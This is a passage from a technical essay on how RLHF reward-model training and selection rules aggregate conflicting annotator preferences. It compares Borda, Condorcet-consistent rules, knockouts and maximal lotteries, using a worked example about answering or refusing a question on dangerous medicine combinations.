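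They also trained models that give each response a range of possible rewards instead of one number. For one version, scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut the rate to 13.4%, while agreement on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. Scoring responses this way is another aggregation rule, which penalises any response that does badly on either criterion.

### How sampling can decide the winner

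So far we have assumed that every pair of responses is equally common. In practice, developers sample responses from a language model, which produces some much more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that the Borda result still holds, except that a response's Borda score now weights each competing response in proportion to how often it is sampled. A response drawn against itself counts as a tie.

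For the thirteen annotators, changing the sampling is enough to make any of the three responses win.

| Sampling shares of A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.526 | 0.577 | 0.397 | B |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.548 | 0.483 | 0.362 | A |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.504 | 0.413 | 0.517 | C |

The annotators' opinions are the same in every row. The half answer (B) leads because it beats the refusal (C) 11 to 2, so its lead depends on refusals being common in the sample. The full answer (A) overtakes it when refusals make up less than 3/13 of the sample, or about 23%. The refusal beats only the full answer, so it leads only when full answers make up more than 9/13 of the sample and half answers less than 1/13.

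The last row could arise if the existing model nearly always answers in full. Suppose the reference model produces the three responses in those proportions. The refusal's reward is only 0.05 higher than the full answer's, so the ideal policy depends on β. It still gives the full answer 91% of the time when β is 0.1, but refuses 92% of the time when β is 0.01.

### Near-duplicate responses

Conitzer and colleagues warned that Borda is sensitive to clones, and reward learning therefore is too. The last row of the table also applies to a set of twenty responses with eighteen versions of the full answer, one half answer and one refusal.

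Far fewer copies can be enough to change the result. With one response of each kind, B leads. Adding two reworded versions of the half answer brings half answers to 60% of the set and gives the full answer the highest score, 0.562 to 0.546. The extra copies hurt B because A beats them all, while B only ties with them. The annotators' opinions haven't changed, and the developer learns almost nothing about them from the new responses.

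Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a formal requirement. When a response very similar to an existing one is added, the two should get nearly equal rewards, and all other rewards should barely change. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement, even with the penalty on squared rewards.

Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving each response a weight. They represent responses as points in an embedding space, and a response's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the set. They multiply the loss for each pair by both responses' weights. Three near-identical half answers then share roughly the weight that one would have had. They prove that this version meets the requirement if annotators' preferences change smoothly across the space.

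They also tested it on answers to a single prompt, with language models as both writers and annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard model's rewards significantly more than the weighted model's. This supports the theory, but a test with one prompt and simulated annotators can't show how much the correction would matter in a real training run.

The weights remove the effect of copying, but the result still isn't neutral. If 90% of the embedding space is closest to the full answer and 5% is closest to each of the other two responses, the weighted fit gives the refusal the highest reward, as in the table. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the embedding and the measure of distance. These choices can decide which response wins when the majorities form a cycle.

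### Why single-peaked preferences are not enough

Single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles among an odd number of annotators, but the Bradley–Terry fit can still depart from the majority. Suppose three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis from full answer to refusal. A majority ranks A first, so A beats each of the others 3 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner.

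The Borda points are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. A would get a higher reward than B if refusals made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, so the sampling can determine which response wins here too, even without a cycle.

There is a case for this result, since nobody ranks the half answer last, while two of the five rank the full answer last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses, and they give the usual criticism that it can favour bland ones. But the developer hasn't chosen broad acceptability over majority support. That priority results from the training loss. An annotator who cares a great deal also counts the same as one with the same ranking who barely cares, which can make the average person worse off.

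A developer who relies on a shared axis to avoid cycles therefore also needs a training method that follows majorities. One way to get this is to change the labels.

### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many voting conditions. They answer that developers usually have only one annotator judge each pair. Every P(y over z) in the data is then 1 or 0, and a response's total in step 2 is the number of rivals it beats. Ranking responses by number of wins is the *Copeland rule*.

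If the labels form a consistent order, the fit reproduces it. The fit also gives the highest reward to any response that beats all the others. The proof needs the penalty on squared rewards because, without it, no finite rewards minimise the loss when the labels form a consistent order.

However, the theorem is about the labels, and when each pair has only one label, the "majority" is one person's choice. Suppose the developer picks one of the thirteen annotators at random, independently for each pair.

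| Result of the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| B beats both rivals | 32.5% |
| A beats both rivals | 28.4% |
| C beats both rivals | 8.3% |
| The labels form a cycle | 30.8% |

The reward model fits whichever labels it is trained on, but another sample of labels could easily have produced a different winner. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, as the InstructGPT contractors did, the model reproduces that person's ranking, so the annotator is a dictator in Arrow's sense for that prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RLHF matches what most people want, and it is a weak explanation for RLHF's success.

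The theorem also assumes that the reward model can give each response any reward, independently of its rewards on other prompts. Suppose thousands of users ask about dangerous medicine combinations in slightly different words, and a different annotator judges each version. If the annotators disagree, a reward model that treats these prompts alike can't match every label. It has to fit something close to the average of the labels, so the Borda result applies again.

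Xiao and colleagues also consider collecting several labels for each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this. An unrestricted fit then follows the Copeland order for the whole panel. With the five annotators above, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the reward order is A, B, C, which matches the majority order. This method can therefore make use of single-peaked preferences, but it needs more labels.

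Reward-model training doesn't resolve a cycle of three responses. Among the thirteen annotators, A, B and C each win one comparison, so all three get the same reward. The 11 to 2 vote for B over C has no more effect than the 7 to 6 vote for C over A. Equal rewards don't change the relative probabilities of the three responses, so the ideal policy produces them in the same proportions as the reference model, which were set by its earlier training.

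Near-duplicates can still break the tie. If the developer adds a second half answer that narrowly loses to the first, A and the original B each have two wins, while C, the refusal, still has one and drops out of the tie.

### When rewards depend on features

To score responses that nobody has judged, a real reward model calculates rewards from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. This can change the result even if the votes stay the same.

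Suppose the only feature is how fully a response answers the question, with a value of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If the reward is this value multiplied by a single weight, B, the half answer, can never come first. The best Bradley–Terry fit to the thirteen annotators' votes has a weight of about 0.26, which ranks the responses A, B, C. If each response can have any reward, the same loss and votes put B first.

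Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the general case, which they call *linear social choice*. As in Dai and Fleisig's proposal, both the reward and each annotator's own ranking come from weighted sums of a response's features. They test whether the trained reward meets two conditions:

- *Pareto optimality*: the weak Pareto condition from Arrow's theorem.
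- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majorities form a consistent order that some weighted sum can produce, the rewards follow it.

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score. It therefore meets Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score. A fit that restricts rewards to weighted sums of features can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues prove this for a wide class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, even if every annotator supplies a complete ranking.

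A small example loosely based on their proof has three annotators and four responses with two features each. Two annotators give the features weights of 1 and 2, and the third gives them weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Value to the first two annotators | Value to the third | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| X | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
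| Z | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three annotators prefer Z to Y, but Z gets the lower reward. The trained weights, about 0.33 and 0.21, depend mostly on the five comparisons on which the annotators disagree. Y and Z have such similar features that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

With β at 0.1, the failure changes the policy's odds between Y and Z by only about 1%, and the annotators barely care which of the two they get. The theorem shows that training can go against a unanimous preference, but not that it will do so when the annotators care a lot about the outcome.

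Both conditions can still fail with a more flexible reward. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for simple neural networks with one hidden layer. Their polynomial examples need more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

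One proposal is to treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, since a large group of annotators will rarely be unanimous. A violation of unanimity then means that a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

Hollender and Kraiczy also examine whether choosing different comparisons could help. Common comparisons and those between very different responses influence the trained weights most. If the feature differences between compared responses are spread evenly across all directions and have the same length, then under some further assumptions a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs outside the training data. The reward can still contradict a consistent majority order, and real responses are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

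### Leximax Copeland

Majority-voted labels help less when the reward must be a weighted sum of features. Ge and colleagues show that in this setting the labels restore pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality under this constraint. Such a rule can't distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow majority, so when it has to override some majority, it may override a unanimous one.

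They therefore propose *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, which fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of feature weights could put there without changing the places already filled or contradicting a unanimous preference. It then chooses the one that beats the most other responses in pairwise majority votes. Besides meeting both conditions, the rule puts a response first if most annotators do, and a response in first place stays there if an annotator ranks it higher.

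The rule still needs a way to break ties. In the medicines example, each response has one majority win, so if the features allow any of them to come first, the winner depends on an arbitrary tie-break. The guarantees also cover only the responses that annotators compared. Different feature weights can produce the same ranking of those responses but rank a new response differently.

### Which conditions a linear reward can meet

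Leximax Copeland can fail to return a ranking if no linear reward (a weighted sum of features) respects all the unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops the assumption that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward and gives an exact test for when such a reward can meet a set of required preferences. It can unless the feature differences between preferred and rejected options sum to zero under some set of non-negative multipliers that are not all zero.

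Suppose B has to beat both A and C when the only feature is how fully a response answers. B's feature value is 1 lower than A's and 1 higher than C's. These differences add up to zero, so no weight can make B win both comparisons.

A linear reward with more features can produce more rankings. Unless the responses' features happen to line up in some special way, it can rank n responses in any order if it has at least n − 1 features. A model with hundreds of features could therefore rank a handful of responses to one prompt in any order, but it must use the same weights to rank the responses to every other prompt.

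When a linear reward can't meet the conditions, Nasipuri and colleagues allow a separate adjustment, or *slack*, to each response's weighted sum. They find the weights that need the least total slack to satisfy every unanimous preference and every majority by a set margin.

If the majorities form a cycle, they first drop enough majorities to break it, without dropping any unanimous preference. One quick method they suggest orders the responses by the total size of the majorities against them, smallest first. For the thirteen annotators, those majorities are 7 against A, 8 against B and 11 against C. This gives the order A, B, C and drops the narrow majority for C over A. If each defeat counts equally instead, all three responses tie. The slack makes the chosen order possible, but the method for dropping majorities has already determined the winner.

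A new response has no slack, so the developer can score it only with the weighted sum. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second version that also penalises errors in the weighted sum's comparisons. They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine experiment, in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions and 768 features. The table shows how often the weighted sum alone reversed a preference it should have preserved.

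| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majorities reversed | All preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Bradley–Terry training therefore reversed a few unanimous preferences on real rankings. It reversed far more of the majority preferences where people disagreed, which is less surprising because its loss, unlike those of the other two methods, isn't designed to follow majorities. These rates come from the same comparisons used to fit the weights. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 comparisons, a close fit is fairly easy to achieve and may not carry over to responses that nobody has ranked.

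## Voting rules that pick one winner from a cycle

In the medicines example, reward-model training puts the half answer first by applying the Borda rule, though nobody chose that rule. A developer could instead choose a voting rule deliberately. This is simplest when they need only one response, such as when picking the best of several samples to show the user. Conitzer and colleagues suggest holding a simulated vote while the chatbot is running, based on people's predicted ratings of many candidate responses.

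A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Such rules differ in what they do when there isn't.

### The rules applied to thirteen annotators

Six annotators rank the full answer (A) first, the half answer (B) second and the refusal (C) third. Five rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The majority margins are 3 for A over B, 9 for B over C and 1 for C over A.

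- *Plurality* counts first places. A has six, B five and C two, so A wins.
- *Instant runoff* removes the response with the fewest first places, passes its votes to each voter's next choice, and repeats until one response has a majority. C drops out, both its votes go to A, and A wins 8 to 5.
- *Copeland* goes by the number of majority wins, so all three tie.
- *Minimax* picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is by 1 vote, B's by 3 and C's by 9, so A wins.
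- *Kemeny* looks for the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. The order A, B, C agrees with 8 + 11 + 6 = 25 of the 39 votes. B, C, A agrees with 23 and C, A, B with 17, and none of the other three orders does better than 22.
- *Ranked pairs* takes the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts B over C and A over B, then rejects C over A, which leaves A, B, C.
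- *Schulze* compares chains of majority wins. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and x defeats y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest one back. The chain from A through B to C has strength 3 and C's win over A has strength 1, so A defeats C. A also defeats B, by 3 to 1.
- *Split Cycle*, which Holliday and Pacuit proposed, finds the smallest margin in each cycle and discards that win. Any response that no remaining win counts against is a winner. Here the rule discards C's win over A, so A wins.

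In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, A wins under most of these rules, partly by luck. Four voters rank A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7.

| Rule | Winner with the 13 annotators | Winner with the 23 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | C |
| Plurality | A | B |
| Instant runoff | A | A |
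| Copeland | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Minimax, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle | A | B |
| Knockout, one new response at a time | Whichever enters last | Whichever enters last |

The five rules that share a row agree because each one overrides the smallest majority and keeps the other two when three responses form a cycle with unequal margins.

### Knockouts among candidate responses

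Developers already use knockouts to choose among sampled responses. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a model that judges pairs compares the first two responses, then compares the better one with the next response, and so on through the list.

Suppose the thirteen annotators judge each match. The last response to enter always wins. If A meets B first, A wins 8 to 5 and then loses to C, 7 to 6. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. The paper's procedure shuffles the responses before the matches, which in this example would give each response a one in three chance of winning, regardless of the sizes of the majorities.

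Other versions use a bracket. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) pairs neighbouring responses in a list and sends the winners to the next round. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats each comparison several times and takes the majority. Repetition reduces random errors, but it can't remove a cycle in the judges' actual preferences.

A knockout is Condorcet-consistent, because a response that beats every other can't be eliminated. Its winner always comes from the Smith set, since a member of that set can lose only to another member. But a knockout can choose a response that every annotator ranks below another. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, which is a badly written copy of the half answer, and all thirteen annotators rank it immediately below B. If the responses enter in the order B, A, C, D, then A beats B 8 to 5, C beats A 7 to 6,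 and D beats C 11 to 2, so D wins even though all thirteen annotators prefer B.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested a knockout tournament among eight candidate answers to maths, general-knowledge and chess questions. Five language-model judges voted on every match, each told to look at a different aspect, such as logic or factual accuracy. Each judge's own preferences were consistent in 89% to 98% of triples. These figures don't show how often the majority vote was consistent, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when all five judges are consistent.

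One paper drew five random knockout brackets per problem and concluded that the bracket made little difference. But on one set of competition maths problems, answers by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored between 36.6% and 40.9% depending on the bracket. That 4.3-point range exceeds the knockout's 3.2-point lead over its closest competitor there.

For a task about legal chess moves, Guan and Du also ran all 28 possible comparisons for each problem. The Copeland winner was correct 75.7% of the time, compared with 70% for the knockout, which needs only seven comparisons. At least one of the eight candidates was correct in 80% of problems. Correct answers won 87.9% of their matches against incorrect ones. At that rate, a lone correct answer would win all three of its knockout matches about 68% of the time.

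Those questions have right answers, so a judge who prefers a wrong one has made a mistake. The dispute over the medicines question, which has no answer key, is about values, and the order of entry settles it.

### When the choice of rule matters

If there is a Condorcet winner, every Condorcet-consistent rule picks it. Copeland picks it because it has the most wins, and minimax because it has no defeats. Kemeny ranks it first because moving it to the top of any ranking that places it lower increases the number of pairwise votes the ranking agrees with. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle pick it because no majority prefers another option to it. The developer then only has to choose between these rules and ones like Borda, plurality and instant runoff, which can pick a different option.

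Without a Condorcet winner, the Smith set has several members (assuming no ties), and Condorcet-consistent rules can disagree about which one wins. With three responses, Copeland's rule ties all three, while the margin-based rules pick one. With four, the margin-based rules can also disagree with each other.

Suppose fifteen annotators judge the medicines question. Six rank the responses A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 3. Now suppose there is a fourth response, D, which asks why the user wants to know. Seven annotators rank D first and eight rank it last, so it loses to each of the others by one vote.

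Minimax picks D, because D's worst defeat is by 1 vote and every other response has a loss of at least 3. Ranked pairs accepts B over C and A over B, rejects C over A, then accepts all three wins over D, so it picks A. Holliday and Pacuit use an example with the same structure to argue against minimax. The cycle is a reason to doubt the majorities among A, B and C, but not their wins over D.

Holliday and Pacuit also object to Schulze because it lets one candidate defeat another indirectly. In the thirteen-annotator example, Schulze counts A as defeating C even though a majority prefers C to A. They think this would be hard to justify to C's supporters. Split Cycle requires a direct majority, but it leaves more ties. In their simulations with ten candidates and 5,001 voters who rank at random, Split Cycle had more than one winner about 20% of the time, compared with 2% for Schulze. They regard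 random rankings as a worst case, so ties should be rarer in practice.

### Near-duplicate responses

Holliday and Pacuit call a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. In the fifteen-annotator example, nobody ranks D between any two of A, B and C, so those three are clones. If only one of them were available, it would beat D 8 to 7, but with all three present, minimax picks D. A developer could therefore make the less popular option win by sampling more versions of the popular one.

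Adding clones can change the Kemeny winner too. With the thirteen annotators, the order A, B, C overrides only C's win over A, by 1 vote. If the developer adds three reworded refusals, that order overrides four such wins, with a total margin of 4. Putting B first, then the refusals, then A overrides only A's win over B, by 3 votes, so the half answer B now wins. Adding a second half answer can also break Copeland's three-way tie.

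Instant runoff resists clones because, when it removes one, that clone's votes pass to the next clone on each ballot. Schulze and Split Cycle also resist clones, as does ranked pairs if the developer breaks ties carefully. Split Cycle does so because all the clones have the same margin against any given outsider. If a cycle runs through several clones and an outsider, replacing those clones with a single one doesn't lower the cycle's smallest margin. Adding a clone therefore doesn't change which of the wins between clones and outsiders Split Cycle keeps.

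These guarantees cover exact clones. Two wordings of the same answer may not qualify, because some annotators will rank a different answer between them.

### Adding annotators and merging groups

Some rules have the flaw that extra support for a response can make it lose. In the knockout where A meets B and the winner meets C, the thirteen annotators elect C, the refusal. If four more annotators join who rank C first, B second and A third, C loses, because B now beats A 9 to 8 and then beats C 11 to 6. Hervé Moulin gave an example of this kind in 1988, which Holliday and Pacuit retell.

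According to one comparison, adding voters who rank the winner first can make that candidate lose under Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze, but not under minimax, Split Cycle, instant runoff or plurality. Under instant runoff, however, adding voters who rank a candidate last can make that candidate win.

Moulin also proved a broader result, usually called the no-show paradox. With four or more alternatives, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always picks a single winner has some profile where x wins, but y wins once new voters who prefer x to y join. This never happens under Borda, because each new voter gives x more points than y.

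Holliday and Pacuit think this condition is too strong. In one of their examples, adding two voters who both prefer b to d changes the winner from b to d. The new margins are the same as the old ones with the candidates' names switched, and d is now where b was. Any rule that uses only the margins and chose b before must therefore choose d now. The new voters also ranked b's strongest rival above b, and d above d's strongest rival.

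Paid annotators don't usually decide whether to take part, so they are unlikely to abstain strategically. But a developer who collects more labels can still move the result in the wrong direction.

A developer who merges data from two groups, such as annotators in different countries, faces a related problem. In voting theory, *reinforcement* requires that if both groups separately choose the same winner, the merged group chooses it too. Suppose a second group, with sixteen members, judges the medicines question.

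| Group | Rankings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 | 6 A, B, C; 5 B, C, A; 2 C, A, B | A wins after dropping C over A |
| Second 16 | 6 A, C, B; 5 C, B, A; 5 B, A, C | A wins after dropping B over A |
| All 29 | Both lists together | B beats A 15 to 14 and C 16 to 13 |

Minimax, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all choose A in each group. But B is the Condorcet winner of the merged group, so all five choose B there.

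H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing winners satisfies reinforcement. Borda and plurality satisfy it because points from the two groups add up. Kemeny satisfies a version for whole rankings. If both groups produce the same ranking, the merged group does too, since the numbers of agreements also add up. The two groups in the table agree on the winner but not on the ranking, so this version doesn't apply to them. Young and Levenglick showed that Kemeny is the only rule with this property that treats alternatives alike and meets a Condorcet condition for rankings.

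### Computing and labelling costs

Copeland and minimax need only the table of majority margins. For Schulze and Split Cycle, the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of responses, reaching about 27 million for 300 responses. Ranked pairs is easy to run once the developer has fixed an order for breaking ties. Finding every response that could win under some tie-break is hard, so Holliday and Pacuit tested ranked pairs with at most seven candidates.

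John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case as the number of responses grows. This hardly matters for nine responses, which have only 362,880 possible orders, but it could matter for hundreds.

Sana and colleagues offer a fast alternative that deletes the smallest majorities, whether or not they are part of a cycle, until no cycle is left. It then returns any ranking that fits the remaining majorities. They prove that no rule can do better on their measure of respect for majorities, but this measure depends only on the largest majority that a ranking overrides. In the fifteen-annotator example, their method deletes D's three narrow defeats before it reaches the cycle. It can then rank D first without changing its score.

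Labels are likely to cost more than computation. Comparing every pair among 300 responses takes 44,850 comparisons, so a panel of thirteen would make 583,050 judgements. A knockout needs 299 comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses knockouts to pick a single response and compares all pairs, or a sample of them, when it needs a rating for every response. The simulated votes that Conitzer and colleagues propose would give every pairwise result without collecting a label for each pair, because the results follow from the predicted ratings of each response. The developer could then run any of these rules, but the result would depend on how good the predictions are.

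### Should the weakest majority give way?

The strongest reason to override the smallest majority is that it provides the least evidence. If a population is evenly divided between two responses, a panel of thirteen must still produce a majority of at least 7 to 6, but it would split 11 to 2 or wider only about 2% of the time. The vote for C over A could easily be due to who happened to be on the panel, while the vote for B over C probably isn't.

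Young developed a statistical argument for the Kemeny ranking in 1988. Suppose there is a correct ranking and each pairwise vote independently matches it with the same probability p, which is above one half. The probability of the observed votes is then the product of a factor of p for each vote that agrees with the correct ranking and a factor of 1 − p for each vote that disagrees. The Kemeny ranking agrees with the most votes, so it makes the observed votes most probable. But its lead over other rankings can be small. With p at 0.6, the order A, B, C makes the thirteen annotators' votes only 2.25 times as probable as B, C, A does.

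Another argument for choosing A doesn't assume that a correct ranking exists. A is the closest to being a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each rival. It would become one if two more annotators ranked it first, while B would need four and C would need ten.

One argument against overriding the narrowest majority is that the size of a majority doesn't measure what is at stake. Here, the narrowest majority prefers refusing a risky request (C) to answering it in full (A), and overriding it treats that choice as the least important one. If the annotators disagree about values, the seven who prefer a refusal aren't making an error that a larger panel would correct.

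The result also depends on a response that doesn't win. Without the half answer, the refusal would have beaten the full answer 7 to 6, but with it, these rules choose the full answer. Holliday and Pacuit accept this in a similar three-candidate example because voters' preferences involving the third candidate are also relevant to the result.

Small changes in the votes can also alter which majority is weakest. If one of the six annotators who rank A, B, C changed to B, C, A, then A would beat B by only 1 vote and C would beat A by 3. All five rules would then pick B instead of A. A developer should therefore check whether changing a few votes would change the winner before treating that winner as the panel's choice.

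### Borda and broad acceptability

Borda picks the half answer in the medicines example. Only two annotators rank it last, while five rank the full answer last and six the refusal. Its average rank is 1.77, against 1.92 for the full answer and 2.31 for the refusal. If the developer wants a default that few people strongly object to, these rankings are a reasonable argument for the half answer, even though eight of the thirteen annotators prefer the full answer to it.

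Borda also avoids the worst result of minimax, which is picking a response that loses to every other one. Such a response gets less than half the votes in each comparison, so its Borda score is below one half. The scores of all the responses average one half, so some other response must score higher. In the fifteen-annotator example, Borda gives D 21 points and A and B 24 each. Plurality, like minimax, would pick D, because seven people rank it first.

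Borda also has a practical advantage over majority-based rules, which need enough votes on each pair to tell which side is ahead. A Borda score only counts pairwise wins, as Stanford notes, so a developer can estimate it by showing random pairs to random annotators.

But a response can have a good average rank and still be unacceptable to some annotators. The two annotators who rank the half answer last think it is dangerous, and Borda gives their objection the same weight as a mild dislike. A response's average rank also depends on which other responses are in the comparison. To learn whether people find a response acceptable, a developer could ask them directly.

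Duncan Black, who proved the median voter result, suggested choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. This compromise follows a clear majority choice and uses breadth of support only to settle cycles. It would choose the half answer here, but it is still sensitive to near-duplicates, as Borda is, whenever the majorities form a cycle at the top.

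## Maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback

Whichever single winner a rule picks from a majority cycle, some majority prefers another response. A language model doesn't need a single winner, because it produces different responses with different probabilities. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) trains a policy towards such a distribution by treating alignment as a game between two policies.

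### The margin game

In a two-player game, each player chooses a response to the medicines question without seeing the other's choice. A player's score is the majority margin of their response over the other player's. The thirteen annotators' votes give the first player these scores.

| First player's choice | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| B (half answer) | −3 | 0 | 9 |
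| C (refusal) | 1 | −9 | 0 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to something, so a careful player randomises. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. The lottery is maximal if its expected margin is at least zero against each response, which requires

- c ≥ 3b, so that it doesn't lose to A
- a ≥ 3c, so that it doesn't lose to B
- 9b ≥ a, so that it doesn't lose to C.

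Together these inequalities give 9b ≥ a ≥ 3c ≥ 9b, so all three must be equalities. The only maximal lottery gives the full answer with probability 9/13 (69%), the half answer with probability 1/13 (8%) and the refusal with probability 3/13 (23%).

The half answer, B, has the highest Borda score but the lowest probability. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's is low because the vote between A and C is close. B's large win over C instead raises the probability of A, because an opponent could exploit that win by playing B, and A beats B.

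Oddly, an option can gain probability when an annotator ranks it lower. If one of the six annotators who rank A, B, C moved B to the top, A's margin over B would fall from 3 to 1, but A's probability would rise to 9/11, or 82%.

Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with introducing maximal lotteries and Peter Fishburn with developing the theory in 1984. Linear programming can quickly find a maximal lottery from the table of margins. Researchers have also used maximal lotteries to evaluate AI agents.

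### What the lottery guarantees

Maximal lotteries satisfy reinforcement, which every Condorcet-consistent rule for picking winners fails. If the same lottery is maximal for two groups, its expected margin against every response is at least zero in both. Margins add when the groups merge, so the lottery is still maximal. In the earlier example with groups of 13 and 16 annotators, the margin-based rules chose A in each group but B in the merged one. The second group's maximal lottery gives A 6/16, B 6/16 and C 4/16. The first group's is different, so reinforcement doesn't apply and the merged group can choose B.

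Maximal lotteries also satisfy a form of participation, meaning that an annotator who joins the panel never prefers the old lottery to the new one. Here, preferring the old lottery means that if one response is drawn from each, the annotator is more likely to favour the old lottery's response than the new one's. The old lottery does at least as well as the new one among the existing annotators, and the new lottery does at least as well as the old one among everyone. These two comparisons differ only by the newcomer's vote, so that vote can't favour the old lottery. Moulin's no-show paradox doesn't apply because it concerns rules that always pick a single winner.

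Exact clones don't affect the outcome. If the developer adds three reworded refusals that every annotator ranks next to the original, the refusals still get a total probability of 3/13. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose the developer adds A′, a lightly edited full answer. One annotator who preferred the refusal to A prefers A′ to the refusal, and seven of the thirteen prefer A′ to A. If the annotators otherwise rank A′ against B and C as they ranked A, then A′ beats A by 7 to 6, C by 7 to 6 and B by 8 to 5. A′ is now the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, so the refusal falls from 23% to zero. A developer who samples hundreds of similar responses has many chances to add one that flips a majority in this way.

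Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that, given some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both reinforcement and a strong version of independence from clones. Rules that don't use probabilities can't satisfy both.

Brandl and Brandt then proved a counterpart of Arrow's theorem in 2020 for methods that turn individual preferences over lotteries into a collective preference over lotteries. Only one such method satisfies Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and equal treatment of voters, and its top choice is the maximal lottery. Based on this result, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that circumvents Arrow's theorem.

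This escape works only if the collective preference over lotteries may be intransitive and each person's ranking of the responses determines how that person compares lotteries. Someone who would accept a slightly worse answer most of the time to avoid a small chance of a dangerous one can't express that preference. IIA also applies only to comparisons between lotteries, not to the probabilities a lottery gives each response. The thirteen annotators' lottery always gives the full answer when the refusal isn't an option, but adding the refusal gives the half answer a probability of 1/13, even though no annotator's ranking of the full and half answers changes.

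### When the lottery randomises

Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. Always choosing the Condorcet winner beats any other strategy, so no other lottery is maximal. If there is no Condorcet winner, every response loses to some other response, so none is maximal on its own. The lottery must then mix at least three responses, because always playing the stronger of two would beat any mixture of them.

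The maximal lottery also gives no weight to responses outside the Smith set. Suppose a lottery gave weight to responses both inside and outside the set. A second lottery that kept only the inside responses, in the same proportions, would tie with that part of the first and beat the rest, so the first wouldn't be maximal. If all the weight were outside, any member of the Smith set would beat the lottery. In the fifteen-annotator example, minimax picked D, the question about the user's reasons, although D lost to every other response. The maximal lottery gives D no weight and picks A, B and C with probabilities 7/15, 3/15 and 5/15.

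The mixing preserves minority preferences only in part, although Liu and colleagues see it as a way to do so, especially on prompts that ask for opinions. If one response beats each rival by 7 to 6, the lottery always picks that response, even though six annotators prefer the rival in each comparison. Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't match support, since five of the thirteen annotators rank the half answer first and it gets 8%. A *random dictatorship*, which follows the first choice of one person drawn at random, would give it 5/13, or about 38%. *Jackpot!* suggests that a language model resembles a random dictatorship before developers fine-tune it, with each writer's influence proportional to how much text they contributed.

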